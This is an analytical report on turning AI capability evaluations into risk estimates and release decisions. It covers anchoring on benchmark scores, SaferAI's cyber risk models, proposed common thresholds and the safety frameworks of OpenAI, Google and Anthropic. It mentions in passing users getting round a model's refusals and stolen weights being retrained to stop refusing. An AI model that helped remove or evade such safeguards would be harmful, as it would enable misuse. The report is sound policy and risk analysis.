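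SecureBio also proposes a way to make cheap tests more informative. Researchers would record where people in a laboratory trial got stuck, write benchmark tasks about those problems, and check whether models that do better on the tasks also help people more. Rodriguez and colleagues' study of the AI conversations in Hong and colleagues' trial was a step in this direction. If scores on the tasks closely tracked how much models help people, a few expensive trials could calibrate many cheap tests. But researchers would need trials of several models to check this, and so far there has been only one large trial.

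These replies explain why researchers test what they do and make a fair case for continuing, but they don't make the neglected factors less important. An analyst still has to use a wide range for intent, even if researchers had a good reason not to study it.

### Does a precise score distort estimates?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel gave 10 and 45% when it gave 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

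Experts are susceptible too. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents inspected a house and gave valuations that moved with the asking price they had been given, although few named it as a main consideration. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose about five.

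Tversky and Kahneman also discussed an experiment that resembles judging whether a long attack will succeed. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles are red (replacing the marble each time) than on drawing one red marble from a bag in which half are. But the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little. Someone who learns that a model can get attackers through one step 90% of the time may similarly overestimate the attackers' chance of getting through seven.

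The same habit can make people underestimate risk. Most people prefer a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, although the second bet wins 52% of the time. An analyst who sees that each attack has a low chance of success may therefore underestimate the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds.

Some numbers anchor estimates more strongly than others. In a 1997 experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, a figure for the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. A virology score of 61% may therefore have little direct effect on an estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic, which is a different kind of quantity. The ratio of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's uplift trials seems more likely to distort risk estimates. It compares marks for a written protocol,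 but a reader could easily take it to mean that the risk has almost doubled.

Developers don't seem to simply anchor on scores when they make decisions. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this judgement depends mostly on subjective evaluations by possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but wanted more experts and new automated tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability. OpenAI kept the rating anyway. However, a rating with so few levels would hide small effects of the scores, and experts who know a model's scores could still be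 influenced by them.

### Testing forecasters for anchoring

The forecasting studies on AI and bioterrorism can't show whether scores distort estimates. Righetti's reviewers all saw his figures before giving their own, and Parry and colleagues told their whole panel the result of the laboratory trial, so neither study had a comparison group without that information. The panel had expected AI to help novices much more than it did. High benchmark scores might have misled the panel, but they can't explain why it also overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

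A better study would use a control group. The organisers would ask forecasters who didn't know a model's scores to estimate its risk, then randomly divide them into two groups. One group would read a description of the model, the other would read the same description with the scores added, and both would estimate the risk again. If the scores made no difference to the second group's estimates, the claim that forecasters anchor on scores would look weak.

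If the scores did change people's estimates, that still might not be a bias, because informative scores should change people's minds. So a third group could see a score from a saturated test, which carries almost no information. If their estimates moved too, that would be anchoring. The organisers could also ask everyone beforehand how likely various scores would be if the model were dangerous and if it weren't. They could then use Bayes' theorem to work out the estimate each person should reach on their own assumptions, and compare it with the one that person gave.

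Such a study might need a lot of people, because risk estimates vary so much. If two-thirds of forecasters are within a factor of ten of the median, and scores double the typical estimate, the study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing each person's answers before and after would cut that to about 35 per group, if the two answers had a correlation of 0.9. But people may anchor on their first answer and change it too little.

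Most specialists already know the scores of released models, but with the developer's permission, a forecasting group could run the study after an evaluator has a model's results and before it publishes them. SecureBio, for example, had preliminary results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October 2026 and published its summary on 2 December. The study would show whether scores influence estimates, but not whether the estimates are right. To test that, the organisers would have to add questions whose answers will be known soon, such as the result of the next laboratory trial.

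### What to do if scores do distort estimates

Even if forecasters anchor on scores, ignoring the scores wouldn't always improve their estimates. In the earlier worked example, passing the easy benchmark should raise a forecaster's belief that a model helps novices only from 20% to 28%. A forecaster who jumps to 60% makes a much bigger mistake than one who ignores the result and stays at 20%. But a positive uplift trial should raise the belief to 80%, and ignoring that result would be the bigger mistake. It makes more sense to decide how much a test should count before seeing the score. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is critical of existing research, but it calls for more precise and rigorous work rather than less of it.

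An explicit risk model can also help, because it includes the factors that nobody has measured. When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biology, they gave no values for the number of attempts or the harm per success. Readers can therefore see that the test results fill in only part of the formula, which is much less obvious from a list of benchmark scores. But a complete model produces a precise figure, which can become a new anchor. Organisers can reduce that risk by asking reviewers for their own values before showing them anyone else's.

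### The sceptics' anchor

Sceptics can point to the easily checked fact that no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic that killed thousands of people. That fact may hold down estimates of risk in the same way that a high test score pushes them up.

The record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the annual probability of such an epidemic were 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be about 96%. If it were 1.05%, his figure with much more helpful AI, the chance would still be about 73%. Thirty years without one therefore favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, even weaker evidence than passing the easy benchmark. Most of those years also came before capable AI models existed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of AI. Each new year without such an epidemic favours the lower figure by a ratio of about 1.01.

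Sceptics also rely on stages that nobody has tested, often arguing that physical obstacles would stop an attacker whatever advice a model gave. Anterola and colleagues point out that this argument rests partly on an assumption about how the stages fit together, not on a measurement. An attacker has a choice of routes at two of the stages, so an estimate based on a single route makes the attack look harder than it is. The lack of tests for the later stages is a reason to doubt that a high score means high risk, and also to doubt any confident claim that those stages will keep the risk low.

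## How can test scores be tied to a stated tolerance for risk?

An alarming test score is less likely to distort a decision if the developer has already set a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. The developer also needs a way to convert the score into a risk estimate that it can compare with that tolerance. The research organisation SaferAI has published a six-step method for this. In July 2026, a separate group used part of the method to propose thresholds that all AI companies could share.

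### What a tolerance has to state

Aviation has an unusually clear risk tolerance, which sets both a severity and a frequency. Murray and colleagues cite guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 33 years to reach a billion hours. Because the limit is set per flight hour, the number of failures it permits grows with air traffic.

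California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, specifies how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may acceptably be. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law as covering risks that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected harm of $10 million a year, and a 0.001% chance is an expected harm of $10,000. For now, the developer decides which of those is acceptable, because the law penalises a company only for breaking its own safety framework.

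Anyone who sets a risk tolerance also has to decide how to add up harm. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could come from one huge attack or from 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each, but only the huge attack would come near the threshold in SB 53.

### From a benchmark score to dollars

In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the main paper allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept mostly common and plausible ones. In the scenario they studied most closely, about ten criminals with roughly $1 million exploit a flaw in the public website of a business with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom averaging about $100,000.

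The second step breaks the scenario into parameters: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each stage of the attack, and the damage per success. In the third step, the researchers use crime data and past cases to estimate a baseline for each parameter, which is its value if attackers had no useful AI. An outside expert then reviews the result. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a bad baseline figure, but the test involved only one specialist and didn't cover estimates of what AI would change.

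The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that stand in for parameters nobody can observe directly. Murray and colleagues have three criteria:

- The indicator is unsaturated, so it can still tell the best models apart.
- Other researchers accept it as a good measure, judging by citations and its use on leaderboards.
- Its tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do.

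The researchers chose Cybench and BountyBench from about two dozen cyber benchmarks. BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, which pay people to find them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive an employee, so the experts had to extrapolate for that skill.

The fifth step connects the indicators to the parameters. Murray, Quarks and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. The experts had to suppose that a particular benchmark task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimate each parameter for criminals with full access to that model. With ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence for each. They worked alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then revised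 their figures. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals. Others thought the hardest barrier to entry wasn't technical, and pointed out that the ransomware gang LockBit had required would-be partners to deposit one bitcoin.

These estimates are awkward to apply to an actual model because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. With up to three attempts at each task, the best system the researchers knew of had solved five of BountyBench's tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113, and treated the system as if it had solved tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks add up to 105, and couldn't solve anything harder, even though it had solved the 41st.

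The human panel had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers used the hardest of those below the cut-off. Their paper ranks that task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task is above the cut-off, and they should have used a task ranked 3rd, which would probably have lowered the human estimate for current AI.

In the sixth step, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The table illustrates one such calculation with invented figures.

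| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group a year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of success | 8% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $400 million | $1.3 billion |

No parameter rises by more than half, but expected harm more than triples.

If 10% of the simulated results exceed $1 billion, the experts' estimates imply a 10% chance that the average yearly harm is above $1 billion. This is different from expecting harm to exceed $1 billion in one year out of ten, because the simulation leaves out variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues also warn that the simulation probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme events, and recommend modelling those separately. The results therefore can't be compared directly with a limit on single incidents like the one in SB 53.

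### Human and simulated experts

A panel can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues used human experts to estimate the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare the two groups.

The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of groups, attempts and damage, their estimate of total harm would be an eighth of the human one. In some of the actual results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was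 more than ten times the simulated one.

The two groups agreed well on probabilities but not on the dollar total, which is the figure a developer would compare with its risk tolerance. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

The simulated experts also produced some strange results. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, access to current AI reduced the modelled risk. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how the researchers calculated averages from the experts' ranges:

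Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000. The average is then 242. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 120, with a range of 80 to 160, the average is 120. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has halved because the range is narrower. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

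### Pairing risk with controls

A developer whose risk estimate exceeds its tolerance may still be able to release the model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Risk managers therefore pair a key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. As the risk indicator rises, the control indicator has to rise too.

Suppose a government tolerates $1 billion a year of added cybercrime from AI, and the ransomware scenario accounts for 5% of all cybercrime, so its share of the tolerance is $50 million. If a model's benchmark score implies $500 million of added harm from such attacks, safeguards have to prevent 90% of it. If the next model's score implies $1 billion, they have to prevent 95%, which means halving the share of misuse that gets through.

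Murray and colleagues describe using their risk models in much the same sequence. They would convert an overall risk tolerance into a tolerance for a single scenario, work out how much protection that requires, and measure whether the safeguards provide it. They don't yet include the last step in their cyber models, because they assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities.

### An attempt at common thresholds

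In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to work out minimum thresholds, which they call floors, for all frontier AI companies. For cyber risk, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, choosing the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage to match that total. For each kind, they then choose how many attempts AI would add and how often the added attempts would succeed.

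For phishing that steals people's passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They assume that AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, adding $19.2 billion. The calculation keeps the success rate of the original 80 million attempts at 10%. If existing criminals also used AI and reached 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion.

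If anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the added harm across all ten kinds of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year. The model's test results affect the estimates for only two of the ten, ransomware and data theft against large companies. For those two, Anterola and colleagues use the model's success rate on AISI's 32-step cyber range as the success rate of the added attacks. The next table shows how the total depends on that result. In the table, commodity crime means phishing, email fraud, off-the-shelf malware and basic ransomware.

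| Full completions of the range | Commodity crime | Attacks on large companies | Total added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.65 billion | $0 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $49.65 billion | $6 billion | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $49.65 billion | $18 billion | $67.9 billion |

(The totals include $0.25 billion from the most sophisticated attackers.)

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year, which they borrow from SB 53, though they acknowledge that the law refers to single incidents. Even a model that fails the range every time has a total almost 50 times that level. Commodity crime makes up about 73% of the headline figure, and that part stays the same whatever the model scores. Taken literally, the calculation would rule out public access even to models that can't complete the range, based on numbers that Anterola and colleagues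 chose themselves.

The part that depends on the score is also uncertain. As a cross-check, Anterola and colleagues multiplied the success rates for each stage of SaferAI's ransomware scenario and got 8.4%, a seventh of the 60% they took from the cyber range. They leave the discrepancy open. Using 8.4% would make the total about $52 billion.

### How robust is the $67.9 billion?

The results scale with the starting figure of $500 billion, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues also vary who can use the model. All figures in the table are added harm per year.

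| Access | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

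Vetted access stays below $1 billion in every column only because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes all but 0.9% of the added harm from the criminals who attack large companies. If 5% remained, the middle estimate for vetted access would be just over $1 billion. The 0.9% is in effect the value of a control indicator, but nobody has measured it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and call for audits of how often vetting accepts the wrong people and how easily users get round a model's refusals.

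Their calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, so they also test what happens if that help cuts the added commodity crime by 25%, 50% or 75%. The total falls to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion, respectively. If that help prevented all of the added commodity crime, $18.25 billion would remain. They conclude that public access exceeds the reference level whatever the effect on commodity crime.

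That conclusion is less secure when several assumptions change together. If defenders cancel the added commodity crime and the success rate against large companies is 8.4%, about $2.8 billion of added harm remains. If cybercrime also costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the added harm falls to about $0.55 billion, below the reference level. Varying one assumption at a time can therefore make a conclusion look firmer than it is. The lower figure doesn't show that public access is safe, because these assumptions are all at the favourable end. Anterola and colleagues have not yet varied the assumptions together in a Monte Carlo simulation, which is part of SaferAI's method.

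### The proposed trigger

Anterola and colleagues don't use their dollar estimates of expected harm to set their lowest floor. Instead, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole cyber range at least some of the time within 100 million tokens. They argue that this marks a real change in ability, and that the floor would stand even if the harm estimates changed. But the floor conflicts with those estimates, because a model that never completes the range wouldn't trigger the safeguards even though they estimate that it adds nearly 50 times the reference level of harm.

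The proposal adds a statistical condition meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. Evaluators would calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of plausible values for a model's true success rate given its results. The trigger would apply if the lower end of the interval were above zero.

This condition does nothing, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded even once. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so one success is enough to rule zero out. For one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

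Lower end = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. The table compares the proposed rule with a stricter one that requires the lower end to be above 5%.

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval | Above zero? | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | No | No |
| 1 of 100 | 0.025% | Yes | No |
| 1 of 10 | 0.25% | Yes | No |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
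| 6 of 10 | 26% | Yes | Yes |

Whether a model triggers the proposed rule depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number in advance, which would stop a developer from choosing it to suit the result, but they don't say what the number should be.

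They considered a minimum success rate such as 5%, and rejected it because someone would have to defend the exact figure. A risk tolerance could supply that defence. In their model, the added harm from attacks on large companies is $30 billion multiplied by the success rate on the range. Ignoring all other crime, this reaches $1 billion a year at a success rate of 3.3%. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year the critical rate is 1.7%, and if it costs $100 billion the rate is 17%. (These rates are recalculations from their parameters.)

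Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which puts its whole interval above 17%, so it would exceed the tolerance under any of the three estimates. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two, and its interval runs from 2.5% to 56%, so evaluators would need to run more attempts to be sure whether it exceeds the tolerance. This kind of rule would connect the score to the tolerance, but evaluators would still have to assume that success on an undefended range carries over to real companies.

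### Why there is no floor for biology

Since no biology test met their conditions, Anterola and colleagues describe only what a future floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor might apply if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would also have to come mainly from stages where the barriers are physical or practical, because models already do very well on tests of planning. Nobody has published the expert estimates.

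Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious, perhaps more than it appears. Suppose the experts' middle estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.2, but they think the true multiplier could be as low as about 0.6 or as high as about 2.4. The 90th percentile is then roughly 2, so the floor would apply. There is little evidence about the later stages, so a range this wide is likely, and the floor could apply mainly because the experts are uncertain. A government might want that much caution about a possible catastrophe, but it should choose it deliberately.

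The floor would also miss some of what the law covers, because Anterola and colleagues designed it for mass-casualty attacks, whereas SB 53's threshold is 50 deaths.

### What happens when an indicator saturates

When Murray, Quarks and colleagues built their risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer tested it on. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark because they considered it saturated.

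In SaferAI's method, saturation caps the risk estimate. The experts estimated each parameter for models that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and they gave no estimates beyond the hardest task they considered. If they thought a model that could solve that task would triple the harm, the method also estimates three times the baseline harm for every stronger model. This estimate can still serve as a minimum if the experts were right about models at that level, but it can no longer show that a new model is within the risk tolerance.

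The experts were also least sure about the hardest tasks, because no model could yet solve them. Their estimates for saturated benchmarks were partly forecasts about AI systems that didn't exist yet. Such systems now exist, so a new panel could revise the estimates with better information.

Replacing the indicator requires a harder test and another round of expert estimates. BountyBench was still far from saturated in July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues put the top score at no more than 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt. AISI's ranges wouldn't help for long, because OpenAI's newest models already solve the harder one in every completed run. Each scenario takes a month of experts' time, so a panel could struggle to keep up. The researchers could make the change smoother by running the old and new tests on the same models to see which scores correspond. An alternative is a composite index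 that combines many benchmarks and adds new ones as old ones saturate. Anterola and colleagues use one from Epoch AI to measure the general pace of AI progress, but a general index is less informative about any particular step of an attack.

### Does the mapping add evidence?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their risk parameters. The score is evidence about the model, but experts have to judge how it affects the number of attacks or their chance of success. If they overestimate how much a given skill helps criminals, the risk estimate will be too high even if the score is perfectly accurate.

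Experts may not be good at this step. Forecasters expected AI to help novices much more than it did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Cyber experts have far more real cases to learn from and may do better, but nobody has yet tested their estimates of AI's effect in the same way.

Claude could easily have made the same mistakes as the panel, so the close match between human and simulated probabilities doesn't show that either set is accurate. Claude was trained on text written by people, including security experts, and it used the same baseline figures as the panel.

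A structured record of judgement is still useful. For instance, it can show a critic that two experts disagree about the number of criminal groups but not about the chance of breaking in. It also prevents a developer from quietly changing what a score means after seeing it. But the resulting dollar figure is derived from the experts' opinions, so readers shouldn't count it as independent support for them. This caution applies even more to Anterola and colleagues' figures, because they chose most of the parameters themselves without a panel.

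The method could produce real evidence if its predictions are right. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI models saturate BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security companies to notice it. A rise wouldn't prove the ransomware model correct, because AI ability and criminal habits are changing at the same time. But if attacks didn't rise, the estimates would need revising. Murray and colleagues also hope to publish predictions before uplift trials in cyber begin. The trials could show whether experts who see only a benchmark score can predict how much an AI model helps its users.

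## Can evaluations guide decisions without a risk estimate?

SaferAI's method takes up to a month of experts' time for each scenario, but a developer sometimes has only days to decide what to do about a model. Developers mostly act on evaluations without estimating a probability of harm.

### Three decision rules

A developer can connect its tests to its decisions in three ways:

- Act when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has chosen in advance.
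- Act when the estimated risk exceeds a tolerance.
- Use risk estimates to choose the capability threshold, then act on the threshold.

Suppose a developer tolerates $100 million of added harm a year, and estimates that each percentage point a model adds to novices' success rate adds $10 million. Those figures imply a capability threshold of 10 points. A trial then finds that the developer's model adds 6 points, or $60 million a year, so the developer does nothing. Later, a violent group doubles the number of attempts, and the same model adds $120 million a year. A developer that compares risk directly with its tolerance has to act at once. One that derived its threshold from a risk estimate acts only after lowering the threshold to 5 points. One that picked 10 points without considering attackers has no reason to change anything.

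Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk estimates. They favor risk tolerances because a tolerance concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may concern a harmless ability. Tolerances also put different dangers in the same units, so a developer doesn't unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biology. And a developer that sets its tolerance before estimating the risk can't choose one to fit the estimate.

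Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions about releases. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. A fixed limit on acceptable risk also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Evaluations of models are much less uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to set those thresholds. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants. Anterola and colleagues describe their dollar figures for cybercrime as this kind of input, not as a rule for releasing models.

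According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 focused more on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

Someone still has to choose the risk tolerance, and other industries agree too little to provide a clear model. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British standard for transporting dangerous substances allows a chance of one in a million a year. A Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations allows one in 100 billion a year, a limit 100,000 times stricter.

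The proposal also has a loophole that lets a company keep a threshold its own risk estimate shows to be too lax. Koessler and colleagues want estimates to inform thresholds but not determine them, so a company may override its estimate if it distrusts it or values the model's benefits highly. They suggest that a company whose estimated risk exceeds the tolerance could at least be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more evaluations. Without some such duty, the estimate might have no effect.

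### If-then commitments

Most company policies grew out of the if-then commitment. A developer promises in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop advancing its models until it does. METR developed the idea with outside advisers in early 2023. By early 2025, as many as 20 companies had agreed to publish such policies.

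*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives a typical example of an if-then commitment. If a model could guide an unsophisticated novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need strong assurance that the model will refuse such requests, and enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights and training it to stop refusing.

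Painter, METR's policy director, thinks such commitments avoid the argument over how soon AI will become dangerous, which nobody can settle. If the sceptics are right, models won't cross the thresholds and the company won't have to do anything; otherwise, it already has a plan. The developer can also try to check the condition before a release, which it can't do with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an epidemic. Painter has seen such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that a lack of safeguards could one day delay their next model.

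This argument works well against people who doubt that models will acquire the abilities, but less well against actor-centric sceptics, many of whom accept that models will acquire them and doubt instead that more attacks will follow. On their view, a model can cross the threshold and trigger burdensome safeguards even though the danger has hardly changed. Someone told Painter, for example, that a start-up might have to halt its research and move its whole team of 30 people onto security.

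The "if" condition is also becoming harder to test. METR spent months creating AI research tasks that would take human experts eight hours, and models did about as well as the humans had after two hours. Painter expected developers to find it increasingly hard to argue that a model is safe because it fails a test. He suggested that some conditions might have to use other evidence, such as how people use the models or reports of incidents. Such evidence could also show something about attackers.

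The policies vary in how much they commit to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and finds conditions for halting development in eight of their policies. Only seven cover elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A developer that does this badly may never notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

### How companies word their thresholds

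The three leading American developers all have thresholds for models that help relatively unskilled people with biological or chemical weapons. The table paraphrases them from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | What triggers the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
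| Google ("uplift level 1") | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic ("non-novel" weapons) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |

OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can help someone do, while Google's depends on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues find the same difference in the two companies' cyber thresholds and conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google's threshold. On a literal reading of Google's threshold, a model that could turn every novice into an expert would add no expected harm if no novice ever tried to use it.

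In practice, the two companies differ less than their wording suggests. Google uses capability tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, to detect whether a model has crossed its threshold, and that threshold contains no dollar figure or probability to compare a test result with. If a model reaches no threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities an attack requires. Google considers evidence about actors after a model has crossed a threshold, when it requires stronger safeguards if past attempts at misuse were frequent and allows weaker ones if they were few.

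Google may also take into account that another company's model is equally capable and less well protected, because releasing its own model then adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its competitors' expected behaviour in this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't say how probable such harm has to be. One of its five criteria for deciding which dangers to track most closely is that the relevant capability can be measured. Dangers that don't meet the criteria can still go on a list for further research. But because a danger's priority depends partly on whether it can be tested for, the policy gives some support to the streetlight charge, that evaluators focus on the dangers that are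 easiest to measure.

The companies differ most clearly on cyber, where capability evidence is strongest. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Google has one. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but Anterola and colleagues note that in February 2026 it stopped treating cyber as a category with its own threshold, which it had never settled on.

### Anthropic's move from tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was close to a pure if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It specified evaluations in advance and intended to test with a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous.

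In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval for each one was impractical. It also dropped the fixed safety margin, because the science of evaluation was too immature for Anthropic to predict how large it should be.

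A full rewrite followed in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. At the lower biological threshold, for example, the argument should establish that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

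That requirement is about likelihood, so it comes closer to a risk tolerance than the old tests did, but nobody has said how large an increase would be significant. The threshold itself is also hard to judge, because a developer has to decide whether a model "significantly" helps people with basic training, and can't settle that from a high virology score or from Hong and colleagues' inconclusive laboratory trial. Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, writing in February that confidently ruling out that threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

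An argument can use more evidence than a fixed set of tests, including evidence about attackers. But reasonable people may disagree about whether an argument is strong, while an outsider can check whether a model passed a named test. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments, probably under national regulation. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which has to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

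The "then" half of these if-then commitments has also become weaker. Anthropic no longer promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry if competitors don't, because pausing alone might let less careful developers take the lead. It commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence of a large lead in building highly capable models but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

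### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra, then unreleased, shows how quickly a capability threshold can lead to a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its higher cyber threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It moved to isolated test environments and stricter monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It published no estimate of the probability or cost of an attack. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

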